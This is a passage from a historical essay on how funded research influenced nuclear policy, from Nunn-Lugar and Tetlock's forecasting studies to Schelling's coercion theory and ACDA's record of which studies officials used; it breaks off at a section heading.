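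On 19 November, Hamburg brought Carter, Perry and John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution to a meeting with Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator. Carter presented the study, then stayed behind to draft a bill with the senators' aides, who were working on a similar scheme. He repeated his briefing on 21 November at a breakfast for 16 senators. On 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the president spend up to $500 million on storing, moving and destroying Soviet weapons. President Bush signed the law on 12 December, and it made $400 million available in the first year.

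The order of events supports the claim that the study influenced the law. Carnegie's own history gets this order wrong: Hamburg placed Carter's presentation in 1992, after the law had passed, but the newspaper report of 22 November 1991 shows that it came before. The study's link to the law is also unusually well documented, because one of the study's authors helped write the bill.

It is hard to know what Congress would have done without the study, because Carter's briefing was not the only thing that changed in the two weeks before Congress accepted the idea. Congress had rejected Nunn and Aspin's plan before the briefing, and the historian Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, notes that some accounts treat that failure as a scientific control. In those two weeks, Lugar's support also made the bill bipartisan, and its sponsors narrowed it and presented it as a matter of national security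 instead of foreign aid. Lugar told the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that his own interest went back to arms talks in Geneva in 1986. Soviet officials, including the deputy minister of atomic energy, came to Washington to ask for help, and Senator Ted Stevens told his colleagues that the visitors had made "a very compelling case". A dissertation by Sara Kutchesfahani, which Soskis summarises, gives these visitors the most credit for convincing the senators that the matter was urgent.

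Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the study, but almost certainly not as quickly. That seems right, because if Carter's team had found the weapons secure, Nunn would probably still have trusted what he had learned in Moscow, but his opponents would have had a much better argument. Congress was also about to go into recess, and by the time it returned, the Soviet Union no longer existed and its long-range weapons were in four countries. Soskis leaves open whether the Harvard team could have done the work without foundation money.

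The law very probably reduced the danger. By 2009 the programme had dealt with 7,514 warheads and eliminated 768 long-range missiles, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up the weapons they inherited. Blanton and Savranskaya (2016), in *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked*, point out that none of the 3,429 Soviet warheads outside Russia in 1991 blew up, which is weak evidence by itself because neglected warheads might have stayed safely in storage too. The destroyed missiles are better evidence, although Moscow had already promised large cuts in the 1991 treaty and would have made some of them at its own expense. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, attacked the programme as wasteful and dangerous, but acknowledged that even firm opponents of foreign aid had seen the value of the emergency effort.

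Nunn-Lugar is a stronger argument for funding university centres than for funding social science. The study dealt mainly with the custody and control of weapons, and a physicist led it. Carnegie also helped scholars and senators get to know each other over years of meetings. The people Ford and Carnegie supported were available when the Soviet Union ended, though nobody at Ford in 1973 or Carnegie in 1983 was preparing for that.

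### A committee without a measure

The foundations also paid social scientists to assess what they knew about preventing nuclear war. The MacArthur Foundation's *National Research Council, Commission on Behavioral and Social Sciences and Education* lists a 1989 grant of $450,000 to the NRC committee.

Tetlock and his fellow editors intended the committee's collection, *Behavior, Society, and Nuclear War*, to lay the basis for more rigorous work, because nobody understood well how a nuclear war might start or how to prevent one. Much of what experts offered as knowledge, according to the collection's summary, "cannot be defended as more than educated opinion". The committee's purpose was to show what these sciences could contribute, so this was an awkward admission to publish. But it was fair, because deterrence theory and the spiral model could recommend opposite policies on the same missile.

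The collection is hard to connect to any decision about nuclear weapons. The committee's most lasting effect came through Philip Tetlock, a newly tenured Berkeley psychologist who attended a meeting in 1984. He told the journalist Krueger that the members realised they had "no metric for gauging our proximity to nuclear war".

Tetlock also noticed that experts easily explained away their mistakes. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalled that American liberals in 1984 feared Reagan would drive the Soviets back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system could not change. Neither group foresaw Gorbachev's reforms. Afterwards, conservatives said Reagan's pressure had caused the reforms, liberals said the failing Soviet economy would have caused them anyway, and both felt events had proved them right. Tetlock decided to make experts write down their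 forecasts beforehand.

### How good were the experts?

Over about 20 years Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who studied or commented on politics professionally. He asked questions with definite answers, such as whether Gorbachev would lose power or whether the United States would go to war in the Persian Gulf. The experts gave probabilities, mostly for events within the next one to five years, and Tetlock checked them against what happened. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

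The experts were overconfident. When they said they were 85 per cent confident, they were right about 65 to 70 per cent of the time. Overconfidence worsens a forecaster's Brier score, a standard measure that squares the gap between a forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25. An expert who says 85 per cent but is right two-thirds of the time does slightly worse, averaging about 0.256. The same expert would have averaged 0.222 by saying 67 per cent.

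Specialists also did little better in their own subjects than well-informed people from other fields. They had trouble beating simple rules that assumed leaders, policies and economies would change about as often as before. Reviewers turned this into a claim that experts were useless, or no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject that reading in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The book showed that experts knew less about the future than they thought, and were less accurate about more distant events.

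American intelligence agencies took the work seriously, and in 2011 their research arm, IARPA, started a forecasting tournament with five teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers selected good forecasters, trained them for about an hour, put some of them in groups and combined their answers statistically. The training alone improved accuracy by 10 to 12 per cent. Their team beat the others so clearly that IARPA dropped the rest after two years. It also outperformed analysts who could read classified information. Government agencies then used the materials to train their own analysts. This was direct use of the research, although it came 27 years after the committee's meeting and concerned intelligence forecasts in general. The method also has limits. In early 2022 forecasters at a company Tetlock and Mellers had founded put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine below 50 per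 cent.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

In 1988, with the committee's help and MacArthur's money, Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people similar questions and added others about changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers after 2022. They counted people as experts if the subject was central to their professional work.

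| | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score, spread of nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Share of forecasts above 50 per cent that proved wrong, spread of nuclear weapons | 23% | 45% |
| Average Brier score, border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Experts on nuclear weapons clearly made better predictions than the other forecasters. They also beat a rule that gave every country the same average chance of going nuclear, even though the rule used the true average, which nobody could have known beforehand. Their warnings came true more often, so they had not simply predicted disaster everywhere. Experts on borders had no such advantage. This may be because a nuclear weapons programme takes many years and leaves signs that specialists can recognise, while a border can depend on a sudden war or a close vote.

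This evidence is encouraging but limited. Only four of the 1988 respondents were experts on nuclear weapons. All the cases in which the answer turned out to be yes came from just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and their answer scale had nothing between zero and 10 per cent, so they rounded many small risks down to zero. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

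The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Period from 1997 | Experts on nuclear weapons | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the first 25 years, so the experts earned better scores, but this is only weak evidence that they understood the danger better. The chance of peace over that period was 89 per cent by their estimate and 82 per cent by the other group's. Someone who initially trusted the two estimates equally should now be only about 52 per cent confident in the experts' figure. If a war had occurred, the experts would have scored worse than everyone else. The two groups almost agreed about the longer periods, so a better record on other questions gives no reason to prefer a different number for those periods.

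The estimates also depended heavily on people's theories of deterrence. Those who thought deterrence was fragile gave much higher chances of nuclear war than those who thought it was robust, and the correlation reached 0.77 for the 100-year forecasts. Tetlock had found a way to test experts on many political questions, but not on nuclear war, the question that had troubled the committee in 1984. To try to get round this problem, he helped start a tournament in 2022 in which people forecast early warning signs of nuclear war and other dangers, including AI.

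### When the foundations moved on

After the Soviet Union dissolved, Ford turned to social justice and education at home. MacArthur kept giving grants for research and writing on security until 2005, but widened them to include migration and the environment. Hamburg records that in 1994 Carnegie renamed its security programme Preventing Deadly Conflict and directed it towards ethnic, nationalist and religious wars. These changes were reasonable, since wars of that kind were killing many people in the 1990s. But they left fewer people working on nuclear weapons, even though the weapons remained.

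Ford had tried to prepare for the loss of foundation money. In 1978 it gave Cornell $500,000 for a permanent endowment, on condition that the university add $250,000 and then pay the programme $30,000 a year, rising over time. Cornell never paid the annual sum. Its president had also promised to look for more endowment, and in 1983 one of his vice-presidents wrote that the university might be "delinquent" on that promise too. Later administrators would not acknowledge the debt. The programme survived on a smaller scale, and its weekly seminar still meets. Harvard's centre did better because the Belfer family gave it a new endowment in 1997. Peace research institutes in Oslo, Stockholm, Frankfurt and other European cities had steadier support and continued through the 1990s without a comparable break.

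Dependence on a few funders also affected what scholars studied. In 2015 two researchers asked the MacArthur Foundation for money to continue a project on abolishing nuclear weapons. Its staff told them to study "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers" instead. Between 2015 and 2019 the foundations of Charles and David Koch, industrialists who distrusted American military action abroad, spent about $25 million on university centres for international security. Some scholars welcomed the money, but Cornell's institute refused to seek it because of how the brothers had made their fortune.

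MacArthur returned to nuclear weapons on a large scale in 2015. It committed $100 million over about five years to what it called a "big bet" on reducing nuclear danger, rather than spreading many small grants among researchers and universities. Its own evaluation in 2021 found that the number of nuclear weapons in the world, and of countries that had them, had not changed significantly. The system of treaties and institutions restraining them was "considerably weaker" in 2020 than when the programme began. The evaluators could find no clear path from the grants to the results the foundation had wanted.

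The grants may have been useful despite the evaluation's findings. A foundation can't control whether presidents keep treaties, and the system might have weakened further without the money. But MacArthur had set out to change world politics within five years, and by that standard it failed. Carnegie and MacArthur, by contrast, had supported the people behind the Nunn-Lugar law for much of a decade before anyone needed their advice, and the law passed when a crisis made senators willing to act. A programme with a fixed end date may end before such a crisis comes. In 2022 MacArthur announced another $21 million for the nuclear field and paid for a research network to rethink deterrence at Harvard, which it had been funding since the 1980s.

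Government money proved no more dependable. In 2008 the Pentagon created the Minerva Research Initiative to fund university social science on national security. It usually spent $15 million to $20 million a year, and $46.8 million in 2024. Little of this money went to research on preventing nuclear war, but Minerva was one of the few large public funders of social research on conflict. The political scientist Jason Lyall used a Minerva grant to study American air strikes in Afghanistan and Iraq, and found that bombing a place was followed by more insurgent attacks there. Some listeners at one presentation were delighted, because predictable attacks could help the Air Force choose targets. They asked him to run the analysis for them in nearly real time, and he declined.

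The Trump administration ended Minerva in 2025. That March, it also dismissed most of the staff of the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress founded in 1984 and which had long paid for doctoral fellowships.

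## Did some of the research raise the danger?

Some historians think parts of this research made nuclear war more likely. They charge that the theorists of stability also taught governments to coerce, that arms control experts served the weapons industry, and that models of rational conflict made plans for fighting a nuclear war respectable. The critics can show that researchers were close to the officials who made the decisions, but they have more trouble showing that the officials would have decided differently without the research. Claims that research kept the peace usually have the same weakness.

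### Nuclear weapons as messages

In July 1961, three years after he explained how mutual fear could start a war, Schelling sent Kennedy a memo on using nuclear weapons in a conflict over Berlin. West Berlin was about a hundred miles inside East Germany, where Soviet and allied forces far outnumbered any the West could send, and Khrushchev was threatening Western access to the city. Schelling thought a threat of all-out nuclear attack was too extreme for Moscow to believe. He thought using nuclear weapons to win a local battle would be no better, because the fighting would then either pause or grow into general war.

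Schelling proposed in a memo using a few nuclear weapons to bargain. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the Pentagon official Paul Nitze, the president would first send a small force down the autobahn. If it met resistance, he would use nuclear weapons selectively while sending messages to Soviet leaders and showing restraint. In the memo, which Gavin quotes at length in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Schelling wanted to plan for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining", in which "destroying the target is incidental" to the message. Success would depend on how well the United States managed the Soviet leaders' sense of risk.

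The memo applied an idea from *The Strategy of Conflict* that Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A president can't convincingly threaten to start a war that would destroy his own country, but he can take a step that carries, say, a 5 per cent risk of one and leave the opponent to decide whether Berlin is worth the same risk. The tactic works only if the danger is real, yet Schelling's writing on arms control was about removing that danger. Jervis noticed the contradiction, and the historian Marc Trachtenberg found it in all the leading strategists of the period.

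McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, noted that the memo had made a "deep impression" on the president. On 10 October, Kennedy asked his advisers whether the limited nuclear steps in their Berlin plan could stay limited. Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense who opposed limited nuclear strikes, answered that such steps would tempt the Soviets to launch a first strike, so the United States should seriously consider launching one itself. He thought the United States could in some sense win. In a 1983 interview, he called sending messages with nuclear weapons "a mug's game" because if one side used three, the other might use six, the first would answer with twelve, and eventually somebody would decide to strike first in earnest.

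American intelligence agencies examined the same problem that month in the CIA's *Probable Soviet and Other Reactions to Certain US Military Measures* (1961). They assumed that American and Soviet troops were already fighting on a small scale, and considered several ways of using nuclear weapons:

| American action | Likely Soviet response |
|---|---|
| A nuclear test as a show of will | At most a similar test. The Soviets might even conclude that the United States was bluffing. |
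| An attack on an isolated military target outside the Soviet Union | Some military reply, perhaps nuclear |
| An attack on an isolated site inside the Soviet Union, with American bombers on full alert | Probably a nuclear weapon against an isolated American or NATO site, with some chance of an immediate all-out attack |

The estimate weakened the case for Schelling's plan. Soviet leaders might dismiss a demonstration mild enough to be safe as a bluff, or mistake one strong enough to impress them for the start of a general attack. Air Force intelligence objected that the agencies had left out more useful ways to use the weapons.

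On 23 October Kennedy nevertheless approved a plan whose later steps included selective nuclear strikes. A year later, NATO's *Berlin Contingency Planning* (1962) described the option of an explosion with no target, high enough to do little damage but visible from the ground. Its purpose was "political and psychological", and the planners wanted Moscow to know that it was deliberate. This closely resembles Schelling's recommendation, but the document does not mention him. The former secretary of state Dean Acheson also treated Berlin as a contest of nerve. In *Report by Dean Acheson*, shortly before Schelling's memo, he told Kennedy that the United States could change Soviet aims only by "winning the test of will".

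Whether the memo raised the danger also depends on the alternatives. Documents at the National Security Archive show that some White House staff proposed a limited surprise attack on the Soviet Union if fighting broke out over Berlin. The attack looked feasible because the Soviet Union had only four long-range missiles in place, according to a 1961 estimate (The American Prospect, 1994). A single explosion over empty land was restrained compared with such an attack.

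But a milder option is also easier to use. Suppose a president with only all-out plans has a 5 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons in a crisis, and that 90 per cent of such uses lead to general war. The risk of general war is then 4.5 per cent. If a limited option doubles the chance of nuclear use to 10 per cent, it reduces the risk of general war only if fewer than 45 per cent of those uses lead to general war. Nobody knew the real figures, and Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October before any nuclear option was used.

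### From Cuba to North Vietnam

Schelling coined the word "compellence" for using threats or limited force to make an opponent act, rather than to deter it from acting. In 1964 and 1965 the United States tried to compel North Vietnam to stop supporting the insurgency in the South. It planned to bomb lightly at first and then more heavily, with pauses in which Hanoi could give in.

Schelling's link to the bombing plan was John McNaughton, his friend and protégé, who by then held Nitze's old post at the Pentagon. McNaughton called the plan "progressive squeeze-and-talk"; the Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred a "full/fast squeeze". The journalist Fred Kaplan writes that President Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, "adopted Schelling's concept". Gavin agrees, and calls the bombing one of the most tragic operations in American military history. Schelling admired the first air strikes,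 in August 1964, as "an expressive bit of repartee".

Ellsberg had worked on both the Cuban crisis and the escalation in Vietnam. In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (1970), he agreed that the bombing closely resembled the theorists' models, but thought it "highly unlikely" that officials had taken the idea from them. Two of the bombing's main advocates, Maxwell Taylor and Walt Rostow, had proposed coercing North Vietnam in 1961. He thought Schelling and Herman Kahn had stated in general terms what officials and academics around them already believed.

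Ellsberg found a more likely source in the missile crisis. McNamara had argued for the blockade of Cuba because it applied limited pressure that could be increased as needed. The Joint Chiefs had wanted a large air attack. Acheson, who also wanted to bomb, put the odds against the blockade at a hundred to one, but it worked. In 1964 the Joint Chiefs again demanded a heavy attack, this time on North Vietnam, and intelligence analysts doubted that anything less would sway Hanoi. McNamara and Bundy had reason to remember that such warnings had been wrong before.

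Theory could still have influenced the Vietnam War indirectly, through the Cuban missile crisis. Arms Control Wonk (2017) reports that Schelling ran crisis games for officials from September 1961 to October 1963, and that the attorney general, Robert Kennedy, took part. Kennedy supported the blockade of Cuba, but blockades had been used for centuries, so officials could have thought of one without the games.

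Ellsberg's own theory of threats shows why Vietnam was a poor place to try coercion. In a 1959 lecture he had defined an opponent's "critical risk" as, roughly, how likely punishment must be before the opponent prefers to give in. If punishment would do the opponent 100 units of harm and giving in would do 20, it should give in once the chance of punishment passes 20 per cent. If giving in would do 90, that threshold rises to 90 per cent. Khrushchev could remove his missiles from Cuba without endangering his government, and American aircraft could have destroyed them quickly if he refused. Ellsberg judged that North Vietnam's critical risk was much higher, that the American threat was less believable, and that the United States could do little to change either.

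The theory therefore gave officials a good reason not to bomb if they judged the stakes correctly, but they could not use it to work out what was at stake for Hanoi. *Contra Schelling*, a later critique, finds lasting value in Schelling's work on limiting nuclear escalation but says that his assumptions about coercion were doubtful even during the Cold War.

Schelling's ideas may have influenced the pace of the bombing, since McNaughton favoured gradual pressure over a sudden blow. They do not explain well why officials decided to bomb at all. Bundy said that officials also had other aims, such as reassuring the government in Saigon. The Joint Chiefs would have bombed more heavily, and Ellsberg thought their approach would have been a worse disaster. The theory came closest to raising the nuclear danger in a passage of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence* about a similar campaign against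 China. Schelling wrote that nuclear weapons were "sure to be considered" for such a campaign.

### Advisers with contracts

The historian Benjamin Wilson, who traced Schelling's idea of stability to Keynesian economics, argues in his book *Strange Stability* that an elite group of science advisers "wore a progressive face" while protecting the existing military establishment and hindering disarmament, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025).

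According to Matias's (2026) review of Wilson's book, also titled *Strange Stability*, Wilson used private letters, official records and financial papers to show that the same experts advised the government, campaigned publicly for arms control and worked privately for weapons makers. They settled on what Wilson calls "development without deployment", which meant continuing to research a weapon while opposing its construction. This let them criticise the arms race and still be paid to work on it. The word "stability" helped because it was vague enough to support whatever policy they favoured at the time.

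Wilson's most striking case is a 1968 *Scientific American* article by the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, which became a model for later scientists who wanted to warn the public about dangerous weapons. The article opposed a missile defence system, but Wilson found that the first draft had supported it and that the magazine's editors had steered the two men to the opposite conclusion. Both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time.

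Early reviews of *Strange Stability* have mostly praised it. Publishers Weekly calls it "eye-opening" and accepts that the scientists had a financial reason to escalate the arms race. Matias is also sympathetic, and sees similar conflicts of interest in AI research. He mentions a review in which Michael Axel, a US Navy commander, suggests that the scientists also had so much influence because governments rarely use nuclear weapons, and so have little experience to go on and must rely on experts' forecasts. On that view, the experts would have been powerful even if no company had paid them.

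Wilson's evidence shows a serious conflict of interest, which readers of the 1968 article had a right to know about, but it does not show how far money determined the advice. Weapons makers could expect to earn more from building a missile defence than from studying one, so Bethe and Garwin's published position went against their clients' larger interest. Research without deployment could also be defended on its merits, because a government that had stopped all work on missile defence would have found it harder to judge whether the Soviet system worked, or to respond if Moscow broke a treaty. But research also makes the next weapon available and gives the rival a reason to do its own research.

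A better test would compare advisers who had contracts with equally qualified ones who did not. If both groups favoured development without deployment, money is probably not the main explanation. The test could also check whether individuals changed their advice when they gained or lost a contract. Even then, the results would apply more to physicists than to social scientists. RAND's social scientists did depend on Air Force money, but Wohlstetter's team still told the Air Force that its bombers were unsafe.

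### Carter's directive

In 1980 President Carter, who had come to office hoping to reduce nuclear weapons, signed Presidential Directive 59. It committed the United States to being able to fight and prevail in a nuclear war that might last weeks or months. In *Deterrence*, Amadae (2015) blames the logic of game theory for this change.

The older policy was mutual assured destruction, in which each side could devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike. American planners had defined devastating the Soviet Union as killing about a third of its population. Amadae argues that Schelling tried to defend the policy but weakened it by treating the nuclear rivalry as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each government must assume that its rival wants dominance.

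The threat to retaliate also makes little sense for a player who cares only about consequences. Once deterrence has failed, destroying Soviet cities would kill millions of people and achieve nothing. A rational enemy might therefore doubt the threat, especially from a president as scrupulous as Carter. Amadae argues that strategists who reasoned this way could solve the problem only by making threats that would be worth carrying out, which required being able to win at every level of fighting.

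She traces the directive to a memorandum that Nixon signed in January 1974, when James Schlesinger was secretary of defense. It called for limited nuclear strikes that would spare some valuable targets, so that the United States could threaten them later. Another aim was to stop the Soviet Union from recovering faster than the United States after a war. Officials said they no longer targeted civilians as such, but industry is in cities, and documents from the Carter administration confirm that civilians remained targets.

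In *Strategic Forces*, Schlesinger (1974) gave Congress a simpler reason for the change. He said that a massive build-up of Soviet missiles had undermined assured destruction, and that the country needed options "other than suicide or surrender". Critics replied that such options made nuclear war thinkable. The political scientist Brian Auten gives a similar reason to Schlesinger's, arguing that Carter's advisers changed their minds because they learned more about Soviet power. Amadae answers that both countries already had forces that could survive a first strike by the late 1960s, and that more Soviet missiles did not change this. She therefore thinks Carter's team was persuaded by Schlesinger's doctrine rather than by the facts.

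Amadae is right that the Soviet build-up did not force anyone to plan for a long nuclear war. But officials did not need game theory to doubt assured destruction. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, and that promise became less believable as the Soviet Union became more able to destroy American cities. Nitze had argued in 1961 that the United States could win a nuclear war, and he despised the theorists' talk of messages as "a way not to think, promoted by academics". By Amadae's own account, most of the targets in the 1974 memorandum had been in the American war plan since 1962. The directive therefore brought declared policy closer to what the military had long prepared to do.

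The Prisoner's Dilemma is also a poor summary of Schelling's work, because in his 1958 game waiting could be the better choice for both sides. Amadae's argument is stronger as a criticism of how later theorists defined rationality than as an explanation of why Carter signed the directive. Any influence most plausibly came through Schlesinger, who had directed strategic studies at RAND before he entered government.

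### Did the theorists only justify decisions?

The historian Bruce Kuklick argued in *Blind Oracles* (2006) that the theorists mostly supplied reasons for policies that governments had adopted on political grounds. He scorned Schelling's habit of comparing nuclear crises to everyday life. Drivers jockey for position in traffic, Kuklick wrote, but the penalty for failure is "a smashed fender" (quoted in Gavin). If Kuklick is right, the theorists deserve little blame for Vietnam or the 1980 directive, and little credit for the ABM Treaty. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal took the opposite view in 1989, writing that deterrence theory set the terms of debate and "has often influenced the outcome" (quoted in Amadae).

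Historians could test the two readings on particular decisions:

| Decision | Evidence that theory mattered | Evidence that it only justified the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Selective nuclear strikes in the Berlin plans | The option entered the drafts after Schelling's memo, and officials cited his reasons | Earlier drafts already contained it |
| Gradual bombing of North Vietnam | McNaughton changed the pace or limits of the plan because of the theory | The proposals of 1961 already had the same steps |
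| Carter's directive | His staff rejected assured destruction before they saw new evidence about Soviet forces | They moved only after new evidence, or simply approved existing war plans |

Cases in which theory and political interest conflicted are especially useful for judging theory's influence. In the 1970s the government accepted the limit on missile defences that the theory of stability supported, but still spent heavily on accurate missiles despite the theory's case against them. This suggests that theory had some influence, but not enough to stop a programme with strong support.

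Kuklick's conclusion also goes too far if a justification can change the result. Greenberg and Mandell found that welfare research could help one side win a close dispute even when it changed nobody's mind. Government officials disagreed over whether to choose a demonstration or a first strike in 1961, and gradual or heavy bombing in 1964. In both disputes, Schelling's work gave respectable arguments to those who favoured limited force. That could have made them more willing to start fighting, or kept them from something worse. Drafts of the Berlin plans from before July 1961 would show whether Schelling gave the planners a new option or a better argument for one they already had.

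## Why did so much of the research go unused?

The best evidence on what officials did with government-funded research comes from ACDA, which wrote a frank internal history of its work from 1963 to 1969. The agency's technical studies of weapons and inspection helped officials write treaty proposals, but its staff found it hard to say what negotiators had done with the political research. Many of the staff doubted that psychology was relevant to arms control at all. Some of the neglected studies were too academic. More often, a study went unused because no official had a decision to make that depended on it, or because the decision was no longer pending when the results arrived.

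### An agency's account of itself

In May 1968 the White House asked federal departments to write histories of their work under President Johnson. White House officials wanted an "entirely objective" account that covered disputes with other agencies, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). ACDA's staff finished most of its history, *The United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, before Johnson left office in January 1969. They did not use other agencies' archives, so their complaints about the Pentagon give only one side. They also had an interest in showing that ACDA had spent its money well, so their admissions of failure are more believable than their claims of success.

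ACDA's budget was small at first. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations (1963) reported that the agency received $1.8 million for fiscal year 1962 and $6.5 million for 1963. ACDA planned to request $15 million for 1964, including $11 million for research, but the committee recommended authorising $20 million for 1964 and 1965 together. By the end of March 1963, the agency had committed less than half of its fiscal 1963 money. It then committed about $1 million a month to catch up, compared with less than $80,000 a month the previous summer, and the senators worried that it would make a habit of rushing to spend at the end of the year.

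Most of ACDA's research money went to studies of weapons, inspection and military forces. The electronics company Sylvania had a $354,000 contract to design inspections for a ban on weapons in space and for limits on missile tests. MIT had two contracts for political research, worth a total of $210,000. The one signed contract with psychology in its title, on Soviet disarmament positions, was worth $10,704, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total. Yet ACDA's founding law required the agency to provide psychological information, among other kinds, for policy, as the former diplomat James Goodby and the law professor David Koplow note in *An ambitious arms control agenda requires a new organization*.

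### The studies that officials used

ACDA's engineers and contractors studied practical questions, such as whether a country could build missiles secretly and how to stop anyone from tampering with an unmanned sensor. ACDA said its own staff's technical research was the basis for American proposals to freeze missile forces, ban nuclear tests and stop producing material for bombs. It made the same claim about the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from space and the 1968 treaty against their spread. These claims are credible, because a negotiator can't propose an inspection system without some idea of how it would work.

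The agency also ran field tests with the Defense Department. From September 1964 to March 1965, teams of inspectors tried to track production at four American missile plants while other teams tried to deceive them. Some inspectors could enter the buildings and others had to stay outside the perimeter, so the agency could compare how much each group learned. The United States had proposed a freeze on missiles, and its negotiators needed to know how much access to demand. Congress ended the Defense Department's part in the programme in 1967, and the agency then had to reimburse the department for its help, including the pay of military personnel.

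Several legal and political studies also found users:

| Study | Use reported by ACDA |
|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins University, on keeping the peace during complete disarmament | Reinforced a decision to seek smaller agreements first |
| Johns Hopkins University, on international bodies to verify agreements | The International Atomic Energy Agency drew on parts of it for rules on inspecting nuclear processing plants, adopted in 1966 |
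| University of Wisconsin, on Soviet law and inspection | Supplied background for the Senate's review of the 1968 treaty |

The international inspection rules are the clearest case of direct use, because officials had to write a procedure and the study helped them do it. The Johns Hopkins scholars' influence on ACDA is a weaker case. The test ban and the hotline had already turned American diplomacy towards smaller agreements by the end of 1963, so the scholars mostly gave ACDA better reasons for a change it was already making.

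### Political research and psychology

James Bodnar, who wrote the chapter on political research, admitted that it was "difficult to ascertain" how such studies contributed to negotiations. He argued that their purpose was to give officials a better understanding of what allies and adversaries wanted, not to produce specific proposals, and that university scholars could see things that people inside the government missed. This claim of conceptual use may be true, but Bodnar named no political study that had changed an American position. His chapter was classified, so secrecy did not prevent him from giving examples.

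Bodnar conceded that some projects had produced marginal results. The early projects covered broad areas of history and theory because ACDA was trying to catch up on a new subject. Critics in Congress thought ACDA was subsidising universities, and officials elsewhere in the government asked why it wanted the research at all. ACDA responded by choosing narrower topics and planning to do more of the research itself.

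The psychologists had a harder time. ACDA put its Behavioral Sciences Division inside the Economics Bureau, where it studied the causes of aggression, ways of resolving conflicts, and attitudes to arms control in the Soviet Union and China. In his chapter on economics and behavioural science, Alexander Liebowitz wrote that many colleagues doubted whether basic research in psychology was relevant to arms control. But when the division chose more practical subjects, it began to duplicate the work of the International Relations Bureau.

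### Senator Fulbright and the 386-page report

Senator William Fulbright's Foreign Relations Committee had supported ACDA's funding in 1963, but by 1968 he was sceptical of its research. At a hearing that year he attacked the Wisconsin study of Soviet law, using a general concluding statement from its summary to argue that the project had little value and was not worth its cost. The author wrote to defend the work. In a reply that ACDA preserved, Fulbright said he did not have time to read the 386-page report and therefore could not say whether the summary was accurate or "whether an injustice was done."

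Fulbright was careless, but most busy officials judge research by its summary, so a weak summary can make a useful study look worthless. This study was useful to his own committee. ACDA used the study's sections on how the Soviet Union ratified treaties to prepare background material for the senators considering the 1968 treaty. Another part, on Soviet secrecy laws, appeared in a professional journal.

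Criticism of this kind disrupted ACDA's research. Bodnar complained that budget cuts forced the agency to keep changing its priorities, which made it harder to sustain a line of research. He also acknowledged that criticism had pushed the agency to plan further ahead.

### The disarmament that never came

In 1963 American officials expected defence spending to level off or fall, because the government had nearly finished paying for its new missiles. Some towns and companies depended heavily on that spending. ACDA proposed a committee on the problem to Walter Heller, chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, and President Johnson made the committee official that December.

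The committee used ACDA's research extensively in its July 1965 report, and ACDA staff helped draft the main conclusion, that cuts in defence spending need not cause a major economic decline. By then, however, the Vietnam War was pushing defence spending up, and in ACDA's words, the concerns behind the committee "had disappeared".

The report still had some diplomatic value, since American officials could cite it when critics said the United States was afraid to disarm for economic reasons. The research had a second chance to be used, because ending the Vietnam War would cause some of the same problems as disarmament. ACDA staff joined two working groups on the subject, but the cabinet-level committee in charge had stopped working by mid-1968 without producing comprehensive plans. The economists had studied a real problem for officials who wanted an answer, but by bad luck the government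 began spending more instead of less.

### Withheld data and late answers

ACDA depended on other agencies for facts about weapons and sometimes waited a long time for them, in at least one case more than two years. The Defense Department gave ACDA's economists summary figures on the cost of American forces but refused to provide the details they needed to calculate how much an agreement would save. The department may have refused partly because ACDA could have used those details to check the department's own estimates.

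The Pentagon also conducted studies that ACDA would have called arms control research, but the Pentagon seldom called them that, so ACDA often did not hear of them. Relations were sometimes better. The CIA helped pay for research on the Soviet economy, and Evan Sage, who wrote the chapter on military research, thought most of the earlier difficulties over data had gone. ACDA's own bureaus had rivalries too. Its sensor specialists were sceptical when the economists proposed using Soviet economic statistics to detect cheating.

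Sage found it hard to commission an outside study quickly enough for a negotiation already under way. ACDA partly solved this by encouraging a few contractors to keep people ready for urgent questions. Several of these contractors produced work that staff used directly to form negotiating positions. This arrangement works best when the question is narrow and the contractor already knows the subject.

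Other studies began from assumptions that made their results unusable. The first studies of inspection assumed that inspectors on the ground would have to detect any cheating with little help from American intelligence. The inspectors would have needed so much access to military sites that ACDA doubted governments would accept it. Later studies assumed that each country would rely more on what it could observe from outside.

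### Project Michelson

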